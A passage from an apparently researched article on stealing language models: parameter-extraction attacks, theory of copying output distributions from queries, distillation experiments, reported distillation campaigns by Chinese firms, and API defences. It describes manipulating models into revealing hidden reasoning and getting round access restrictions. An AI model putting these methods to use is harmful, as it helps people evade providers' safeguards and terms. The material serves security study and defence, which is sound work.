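The errors are about as small as each format allows. They are larger in individual neurons than in the output, so a copy made from a 16-bit target behaves very much like the original, but its weights are not exactly the same.

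The ReLU attack took 368,432 queries. The SwiGLU attack took 268,088, or 333,624 in FP16, where the attacker has to use longer sequences because tokens close to zero would be rounded to zero. That is between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 in the 2020 attack on a ReLU network. However, this block returns 256 numbers per query while the 2020 network returned one, so the attack needed roughly 65 to 120 output numbers per parameter.

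The targets all had random weights. This matters because the ReLU attack can find a neuron only if some permitted input makes it switch, and Ito and colleagues found neurons in trained networks that rarely switch. Zheng and colleagues leave trained models, positional encodings and blocks connected in series to future work.

### Depth or low precision, but not both

In their survey of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues list one attack on a transformer with several layers, which Lin and others published in November 2026. That attack separates the layers by scaling the inputs. It makes different demands:

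| | Lin and others | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Several | One block |
| Returned for each query | The final vector of every token | The final vector of the last token |
| Positional encoding | Rotary, known to the attacker | None |
| Feed-forward network | SwiGLU | SwiGLU or ReLU |
| Target's arithmetic | 128-bit | 64-bit to 16-bit |
| Targets | Small, artificial | Up to a million parameters, random weights |

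A 128-bit number carries about 34 decimal digits, far more precision than production models use. Lin and others measure how the output responds to very small changes, and 16-bit rounding would erase those responses. Their result shows that stacking layers does not hide the parameters in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that the parameters could be recovered at the precision of a deployed model.

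### The obstacles for a deployed model

Activation functions are no longer much of an obstacle. Besides the SwiGLU results, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recovered the weights and biases of networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and several other functions. Their method requires a function that is almost linear outside a narrow region, as all of these are.

Attention, normalisation and residual connections are less of an obstacle than they were, since an attacker can now handle all three in a single block. However, the attack by Zheng and colleagues requires the attacker to control a block's input and see that same block's output. In a model with many blocks, the attacker chooses the first block's input but sees only a result computed from the last block's output.

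Rounding error from limited precision has also become less of a problem, but a larger one is how few numbers an API returns. The block attack needs a complete vector for every query. With complete logits, an attacker could use the stolen final layer to recover the last hidden vector up to an unknown matrix, but getting those logits takes many API calls and a logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the logit of the token the model produced and no longer accept a bias.

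Size remains a serious obstacle, though the number of queries may not be the reason. The same schedule would take about 11 million queries for a SwiGLU block with the dimensions of those in LLaMA 7B (a width of 4,096, 32 heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons), which has some 200 million parameters. That is fewer queries than the final layer of OpenAI's ada model required. Nobody has tested whether the fitting would still find the right neurons in a network that large. Small errors would also add up from block to block, and LLaMA 7B has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest block extracted so far.

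Token inputs are as much of an obstacle as they were in 2024. In all these attacks on attention, the attacker can send arbitrary vectors. Someone who types text can choose only from the vectors in the model's vocabulary, whose values they don't know. The block attack depends on inputs such as a vector of zeros, a vector very close to zero, and an exact pair of opposites, which are unlikely to be in that vocabulary.

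An attacker who can see a model's intermediate results, which a text API does not send, faces a much easier task. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that keep a customer's input secret from the provider by having the two compute the answer jointly. To save time, some of these systems send the customer the model's intermediate results in shuffled order. Li and colleagues undid the shuffling and recovered close approximations of the weights of two trained language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, for about one dollar in queries.

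## How much of a model's output distribution can be reconstructed in theory

Someone can make a working copy of a language model without its weights if they can reproduce its output distribution, which is the probability it assigns to each possible text. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on.

Theorists ask how many queries a learner needs to get close to this distribution. They usually measure closeness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all texts $x$:

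$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. If it is 0.01, the two models' chances of producing any given kind of text, such as text that mentions a cat, differ by at most one percentage point.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, so no learner can measure their probabilities one by one. An efficient method has to assume some regularity in the distribution. The results below rely on low rank, the same property that exposes the final layer, but here it applies to whole continuations instead of single tokens.

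### A table of histories and continuations

Cut every text at the same point, and call the part before the cut the history and the part after it the continuation. Then make a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and enter the probability of that continuation given that history. For a model whose only tokens are A and B, part of the table might be:

| History | AA | AB | BA | BB |
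|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| BB | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| AB | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| BA | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The third row is half the first plus half the second, and the fourth is a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second. The table therefore has rank 2. A learner who knows the first two rows needs only two weights to fill in any other row, however many columns there are.

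Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, define a language model as having rank $S$ if its table of continuation probabilities, with one row per history, has rank at most $S$ wherever the text is split into history and continuation. Hidden Markov models with $S$ hidden states, which researchers used for language long before neural networks, have this property. The history affects the continuation only through the probability of each hidden state, so every row is a mixture of $S$ basic rows, one for each state.

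### Learning a low-rank model from its answers

Random samples of text are not enough to learn every low-rank model efficiently. Some of these models produce random zeros and ones followed by a digit that usually records whether the number of ones at secret positions is odd or even. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find these positions from random examples. A learner who can choose the history can find them much more easily by changing one digit, sampling the final digit many times, and checking whether its usual value changes.

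*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023), by Mahajan, Kakade and colleagues, introduced the conditional query, in which the learner submits a history and receives one continuation sampled from the model's own probabilities. A text API gives much the same access if it samples without altering the probabilities. The 2023 algorithm worked only for low-rank models that met a further condition. Liu and Moitra removed that condition.

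For any model of rank $S$ with a vocabulary of $O$ tokens and texts of length $T$, an algorithm can provably learn its output distribution to within a total variation distance of $\eta$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in $S$, $O$, $T$ and $1/\eta$. The learner can then generate any amount of text from the learned distribution without querying the original model again.

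The algorithm stores a small set of histories for each position in the text, chosen so that their rows can be combined to approximate almost any other row. In the example, AA and BB would be enough. Real rows are too long to store, so the algorithm keeps only a random sample of their entries, weighted to preserve the distances between combinations of rows. It also finds the histories by sampling, so it may miss some very rare ones.

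To generate text, the algorithm tracks the weights that express the current history's row in terms of the stored rows. These weights give the probabilities of the next token. After drawing a token, it has to express the longer history's row in terms of the rows stored for the next position.

This step can magnify errors. The weights have to stay bounded, so the algorithm replaces its estimate with the nearest permitted combination of stored rows. If "nearest" refers to total variation distance, the replacement can be twice as far from the truth as the estimate was. Doubling an error 100 times multiplies it by about $10^{30}$. Liu and Moitra instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

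$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the true distribution is a permitted combination, replacing the estimate with the permitted combination that has the smallest KL divergence from it never increases the divergence from the truth. Each token then adds a small error instead of multiplying the existing one, but the copy must solve an optimisation problem for every token it generates.

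### Why modern models need logarithms

The theorem doesn't apply to modern language models, because their tables of probabilities are far from low rank. A continuation that is plausible after one passage is usually almost impossible after another, so the rows for different passages barely overlap and no row is a combination of the others.

Suppose a model reads 20 random binary digits and then repeats them, with a small chance of error at each digit. Each of the 1,048,576 possible histories has a different likely continuation, and the table of probabilities has rank 1,048,576. But the logit of each repeated digit depends only on the same digit in the history, so a similar table of logits has rank 20.

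Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied such a table, the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history $h$, as before. Each column is a pair consisting of a partial continuation $f$ and a possible next token $z$. The entry is the log-probability of $z$ after $h$ and $f$, minus the average over all tokens in the vocabulary $\Sigma$:

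$$L(h, (f, z)) = \log P(z \mid h, f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|} \sum_{z'} \log P(z' \mid h, f)$$

The model has logit rank $d$ if this matrix has rank at most $d$ for every choice of histories and continuations. The final layer limits the rank of the columns for any one partial continuation to the hidden dimension, but the columns for another partial continuation could vary in entirely different directions, so the final layer does not guarantee a low logit rank.

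### Measurements on real models

Golowich and colleagues built these matrices for five open models: two sizes of OLMo, plus Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 partial continuations, with 50 likely next tokens for each continuation.

The singular values decreased gradually, with no sudden drop like the one that reveals a model's width. The $i$-th value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above 0.5 in most cases (0.536 for OLMo-7B). The squared error of a rank-$r$ approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values it omits. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, this sum stays finite even for an infinite matrix, so a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix grows. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

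The exponent stayed about the same for smaller parts of each matrix, so the researchers expect it to hold for matrices too large to compute. Before any training, OLMo-1B's exponent was only about 0.37. The low-rank structure therefore comes from training, and it appeared early.

They also used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for nonsense prompts made by shuffling tokens. To continue the target prompt, they added the text generated so far to each nonsense prompt, queried the model, and combined the logits with the same weights. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than those of several baselines, including an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. Calculating the weights required queries containing the target prompt, although the researchers think another model might supply the weights instead.

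### Learning from complete probability vectors

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model has logit rank $d$ exactly when a simple machine can reproduce it. The machine stores a list of $d$ numbers, and a matrix turns the list into logits for the next token. After each token, the machine multiplies the list by another matrix, which depends on the token and its position. Golowich and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn a close copy of such a machine.

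No real model has an exactly low logit rank, so Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the result in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* to models that are only close to low rank on average. If the average error is small enough, a polynomial-time algorithm outputs a distribution close to the original in total variation distance. They believe this is the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible description of modern language models.

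The learner needs a much more revealing kind of query than in Liu and Moitra's theorem. The model must return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary after any text the learner chooses. Sampled text is not enough, as a variant of the researchers' own example with two tokens shows:

| | Logits | Probability of second token | Logits divided by 40 | Probability after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
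| First history | (40, 0) | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| Second history | (40, 20) | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | (1, 0.5) | 0.38 |

A million samples drawn after each history would almost certainly contain only the first token, so the histories would look equivalent. But a weighted sum that gives these rows a weight of 1/40 can turn the tiny difference into a large one. The learner therefore has to know the probabilities of tokens that the model almost never produces.

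The algorithm starts with a short list of continuations and uses them to find the weights for combining the stored rows. It then tests its predicted logits on freshly sampled text. When a prediction is wrong, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to the list and starts again. Each addition covers a direction in the $d$-dimensional space that the list had not covered well, so the number of additions at each position grows only about linearly with $d$. The algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together and limits their size to prevent errors from multiplying.

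Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the approach on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced openings such as "Once upon a time, there was a big house, where a family lived". The grammar was shaky, but the test shows that the approach can produce recognisable language.

### What the guarantee would cost

"Polynomial" can still mean unaffordable. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of queries is proportional to the following expression, apart from logarithmic factors:

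$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, |\Sigma|}{\varepsilon^4}$$

For texts of 20 tokens, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, the upper bound is about $10^{34}$ queries. Doubling the length of the texts multiplies it by 8,192. By comparison, recovering the final layer of OpenAI's ada took at most 20 million queries. The researchers did not try to make the bound tight, and a practical algorithm might need far fewer queries, but the theorem doesn't establish that such an algorithm exists.

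The approximation is a more basic problem. The theorem requires the average error of the best rank-$d$ approximation to be at most $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$. In measurements on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the error fell only as about $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and don't know how much of it a better algorithm could close. Their theorem makes efficient learning of real models more plausible, but the models they measured do not meet its conditions.

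The answers must also be accurate. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that randomness in the serving process can change the logits a model returns for the same text. The learning algorithm still works if these errors are small, but the permitted error shrinks as the texts get longer and the rank rises.

Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support logit queries, which is only partly true. Commercial APIs that return logprobs at all usually return only a few, and assembling one complete vector with a logit bias can take thousands of queries.

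### When an API shows only the top scores

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains about a model's output distribution when an API returns only the $K$ highest scores. The amount depends on whether the scores are normalised logprobs, which give actual probabilities, or relative scores, which give only the ratios between those probabilities.

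Suppose a model's vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the API shows only that A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.2. Since probabilities add up to one, C and D share the remaining 0.1, and only the split is unknown. The two most different splits give all of it to C or all of it to D, and the total variation distance between the resulting distributions is 0.1.

If the API returns relative scores, the caller learns only that A is 3.5 times as likely as B, and that neither C nor D is more likely than B. The hidden tokens might have no probability at all, or each might be as likely as B:

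| A | B | C | D | Fits the logprobs | Fits the relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.700 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0.538 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 | No | Yes |

The last two rows are 0.308 apart, about three times the distance for logprobs. In general, let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $\tau$ the lowest score shown, and $Z$ the sum of the exponentials of the scores shown. Nie and colleagues prove that the largest distance between two possible distributions is

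$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

In the example this is $(2 \times 0.2)/(0.9 + 2 \times 0.2)$, or 0.308. With normalised logprobs, the largest distance is the total hidden probability, as long as there are enough hidden tokens to distribute it in two ways that have no tokens in common.

An attacker who has only relative scores must choose one estimate without knowing which of the last two rows is correct. The best compromise gives C and D a combined probability of about 0.119, and its KL error is 0.126 for both rows. Any other estimate has a larger error for at least one of them. Nie and colleagues calculate this 0.126 as a lower bound, and the true worst case can be higher. If C were as likely as B and D were impossible, the same estimate would have an error of 0.143. With normalised logprobs, splitting the hidden 0.1 equally between C and D limits the error to 0.069.

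They calculated the same quantities for relative scores from a small Qwen3 model with 151,936 tokens, averaging the distance over 3,200 prompts:

| Scores shown | Largest distance between possible distributions | Lower bound on the worst KL error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

The distances are so large because there are so many hidden tokens. Even if the 20th token is only a ten-thousandth as likely as the top 20 combined, 151,916 hidden tokens with that same probability would together be 15 times as likely as the ones shown. The hidden tokens actually had an average combined probability of 0.176 when the API showed 20 scores. That is also the remaining uncertainty if the scores are normalised logprobs, so 0.908 greatly overstates the protection such an API provides.

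These limits apply to one answer at one position in the text. A caller can estimate the probabilities of some hidden tokens by sampling the next token repeatedly, and can make them visible with a logit bias if the API allows one. Nie and colleagues also note that an attacker might combine answers from different positions using the low-rank structure of the logits. Hiding scores makes each answer less informative, but it may not prevent a caller from reconstructing the distribution.

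### Closeness in probability and transfer of skills

A small total variation distance doesn't guarantee that a copy shares the original's most valuable abilities. If one in a hundred of a model's texts involves mathematics, a copy that gets all of those wrong and matches the rest perfectly is still within 0.01 of the original. The learning theorems also measure error over the texts that a model generates from scratch. Any particular long prompt is extremely rare among those texts, so a copy can answer it badly and still meet the guarantee.

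Nie and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They trained a small Qwen3 model, the teacher, on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained students, starting from the same original model, on different kinds of output from the teacher. They measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on Wikipedia text:

| What the student learned from | KL divergence | Accuracy in mathematics | Share of the teacher's gain |
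|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores on mathematics problems | 0.016 | 8.8% | 12% |
| All scores on Wikipedia text | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15% |
| All scores on mathematics problems | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96% |

The student that learned from written solutions was by far the furthest from the teacher on Wikipedia text but by far the best at mathematics. The scores show which token the teacher would choose next at points in a given text, whereas the solutions contain complete chains of reasoning. An API can supply these solutions even if it returns only text.

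The size of the gap depends on the skill. When Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to write short programs, students recovered 46% of the teacher's gain from the top scores and 44% from all the scores, so hiding most of the scores made no clear difference. Students that learned from the teacher's programs instead recovered the full gain. The students had the same architecture and starting weights as their teacher, an advantage that a real attacker may lack.

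## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

Distillation needs nothing from an API except text. The attacker sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the target model $M$, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to answer in the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe the training as a search through $\mathcal{H}$, the set of models the attacker could train, for the one whose answers differ least from the target's:

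$$M' = \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(m(x_i), M(x_i)\big)$$

For a language model, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the target's answer. Suppose the target answers a question with three tokens, and the untrained student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the loss is 1.02. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise these probabilities. If they rise to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17.

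Distillation trains a student model on the target's answers, without using the target's weights. Training adjusts weights that the attacker already has, and the student often has a different architecture and far fewer parameters than the target. Distillation therefore reveals none of the target's parameters, however closely the student copies its behaviour.

According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for doing so. The dispute is about people who distil another company's model against that company's terms of use.

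### Why accuracy comes more easily than fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of copying on image classifiers in work presented in 2020. They sent pictures to a target model and trained a student model on the labels it returned. They also trained the student on pictures they had not sent to the target, so they needed fewer queries to reach high accuracy.

High fidelity was harder because the student had to match the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Correct labels follow patterns that any well-trained network tends to learn, so a student can predict them for pictures it has never seen. The target's mistakes depend partly on chance details of its training, such as its random starting weights and the order of its training examples, so a student with a different training history makes different mistakes.

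Jagielski and colleagues trained copies from the target's own starting weights, with the examples in the same order. The copies' answers still differed from the target's on some ordinary test images, and much more often on random noise or adversarial examples. One remaining cause is that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and training magnifies the tiny rounding differences that result.

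### How much ability reaches the student

Commercial reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but their providers usually show customers only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a second model, called the student, can learn from this limited output. Their target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and one of the students was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used the visible reasoning of an open model to train a helper model to write a plausible chain of reasoning for each of the target's answers. They then trained the students on these reconstructions.

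The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved after training on 10,000 examples. MATH500 has competition mathematics problems, JEEBench has physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
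| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, helper trained on a weak open model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, helper trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, without the target | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| *The target itself* | *91.4* | *85.1* | *66.9* |

The simplest forms of copying made the student model worse. Training it on reconstructed reasoning helped in mathematics and science but not in programming. The cost was only $173 for 10,000 queries. With 15,000 queries, the student scored 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench, closing 48% and 29%, respectively, of the original gap between its scores and the target model's.

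Much of that gain may not have come from GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model of about the same ability, and training on its own reasoning helped the student just as much on JEEBench and more on LiveCodeBench. The runs with the weak open model are a better test of what the target's answers contribute. Training on that model's own reasoning lowered the student's scores to 63.2% and 19.7%, while training on reconstructions based on the target's answers raised them only 2 and 3 points above their level before training. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be most useful against a target much stronger than any open model, but their experiment did not include one.

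These shares are far below the 96% that Nie and colleagues measured in mathematics, but their student started from its teacher's weights and learned from complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues' student was unrelated to its target and never saw the target's real reasoning, so their setup is closer to what a rival company would face.

A rival would also be unlikely to stop after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) followed distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage requires no queries to the target. On mathematics, the two stages together produced better students than either did alone. Distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then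 made it more likely to solve them on the first.

After both stages, students trained on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well as students trained on those models' full hidden reasoning. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, and Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics.

OpenAI found that in coding and defensive security work, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. O'Shei (2026) reports this in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* of 20 November. The result is compatible with that of Javaheri and colleagues, who used different tasks and expanded the summaries into full-length reasoning before training on them.

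### Anthropic's accusation against three companies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this by using resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts.

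| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic | Stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
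| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

A student model can learn from a target without imitating its text. For example, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to CNAS, a target can also be used to generate new training problems and remove errors from existing training data.

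Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in all three attributions and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Its post describes the evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement of that dependence. It uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. When TechInformed reported the accusation, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly.

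Press reports had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek after it released R1 in early 2025, saying that it had trained on the outputs of American models. Javaheri and colleagues note that publications later that year rebutted the claim, including a paper in *Nature* by DeepSeek's own researchers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions in order to harvest outputs.

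### The advisory from three US agencies

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

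The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from it.

The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied, but some of the details cannot be right. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns or included later versions of DeepSeek's models. The errors do not refute the general allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to determine which models were used to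 train a particular model.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an adversarial distillation campaign that it had stopped in July. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as the unauthorised, systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July.

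The operators wanted the hidden reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in visible text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. The number of prompts OpenAI counted on those two days is about a thousandth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported. But it is slightly more than the 15,000 queries with which Zhang and colleagues' student model reached 80.8% on MATH500, so a campaign of this size could still be useful for training.

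OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it does not know whether the rest was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, and the article contains no reply. The evidence that the weakness existed is stronger than the evidence of who exploited it, because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

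### What the campaigns were worth

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. A third of the Claude total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, though CNAS describes it as larger "by orders of magnitude". The companies also did not take equal shares. If all exchanges were about equally long, MiniMax got well over 100 billion tokens, but DeepSeek got fewer than 4 billion, which is less than the R1 data.

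Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect of distillation directly. As CNAS explains, that would mean training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and software engineering. These are probably the easiest abilities to distil, but a company short of computing power would prioritise them anyway.

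CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. Some Chinese researchers have said or implied that their industry depends on distillation, Epoch AI has found gains on particular benchmarks in openly distilled models, and competitive companies would be unlikely to keep paying for distillation if it didn't help. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helped, but doesn't give a good estimate of how much.

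### The case that parameter extraction is redundant

Cost is the simplest argument that a thief doesn't need the target's parameters. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, although training the helper and student models also took computing time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the final layer of one GPT-3.5 model would cost $8,000, and a final layer alone cannot answer a prompt.

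Distillation also produces a working model of whatever size and design the attacker prefers. The attacker can choose which skills to copy, combine answers from several targets, and keep training the model afterwards. Protecting the target's weights doesn't prevent distillation because, as CNAS stresses, the attacker never needs the weights.

The experiments support the claims about cost and convenience, at least for small students and narrow tasks, but they do not show that a student acquires all of the target's abilities. Even after 15,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues' student scored 11 points below the target on MATH500 and 41 points below it on JEEBench. The student must also be a capable model already. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computing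 power is available for training. Larger budgets might narrow the gap considerably, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

### What only the real parameters give

The target's parameters reproduce its behaviour on every input, including rare ones that no attacker would think to try. Parameters recovered up to symmetries do the same. A student model is reliable only on the kinds of prompts it learned from. For example, of Nie and colleagues' student models, the best at mathematics was the furthest from its teacher on Wikipedia text.

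Inspecting the target's internal workings also requires its parameters. Someone who has them can compute the hidden vectors for any prompt and use them to study what the model represents or look for a concealed backdoor. Inspecting a student would show only how the student works, because distillation trains it to match the target's answers, and a network with a different design can compute the same answers in a different way.

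An attack computed on a student can still work on the target, but it may require a larger change to the input than one computed from the target's own weights. The logistic regression from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, gives the input (1, 1) log-odds of 1.5. An attacker who knows these parameters can calculate that the smallest change that brings the input to the point where the answer flips has a length of 0.67. A student trained only on inputs whose second number was zero could match the target perfectly on all of them with weights of (2, 0) and the same bias. The change computed on this student also flips the target's answer, but its length is 1.25, nearly twice what was necessary.

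An imperfect copy of a model can still be useful to an attacker. Zhao and colleagues cite work by He and others in which a copied language model had similar weaknesses to adversarial examples as the original. This is evidence that an attacker doesn't need the true parameters to prepare such attacks, though having them removes the guesswork.

A student also learns only from the answers the target gives, so it cannot copy abilities that the provider blocks. Javaheri and colleagues point to a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which a rival reportedly tried to improve its own model's hacking skills with Claude Fable 5 and failed because safeguards stopped Fable from answering. Someone with the weights, by contrast, could run the model without any outside safeguards and try to train away its refusals. A student offers much the same freedom for abilities the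 provider does not block, and Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections.

So far, however, only someone who copies the stored weight files gets these advantages. The most that researchers have recovered from commercial language models through an API is the final layer, up to an unknown matrix, and only from small models. Because parameter extraction still recovers so little, a company that wants a rival's abilities today has good reason to choose distillation, even though a complete set of parameters would be no less valuable.

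## Restricting outputs and detecting extraction

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs because of the final-layer attack. Carlini and colleagues had a working proof of concept in November 2023, and in December they notified every vulnerable service they knew of. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant worked there. Google made its change after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

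Both companies restricted the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same query. At OpenAI, a bias could still change which token the model wrote, but it no longer affected the top logprobs returned, so callers could not use it to bring unlikely tokens into the list. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023 by blocking callers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer. The combination had given callers logprobs for every position in a prompt at once.

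### Why the attack became dearer but not impossible

Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both logit bias and logprobs reduces the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten, because each answer reveals more. A query that returns five logprobs gives the caller four logits to about 23 bits each, or 92 bits in all. A query that returns only text reveals only which token ranked highest. Since OpenAI let callers bias up to 300 tokens at a time, that answer picks out one of about 300 possibilities and provides at most $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits.

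The same reasoning gives a minimum for any attack without logprobs. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of size $B$, the caller can bias $N$ tokens per query, and the permitted error is $\varepsilon$, then

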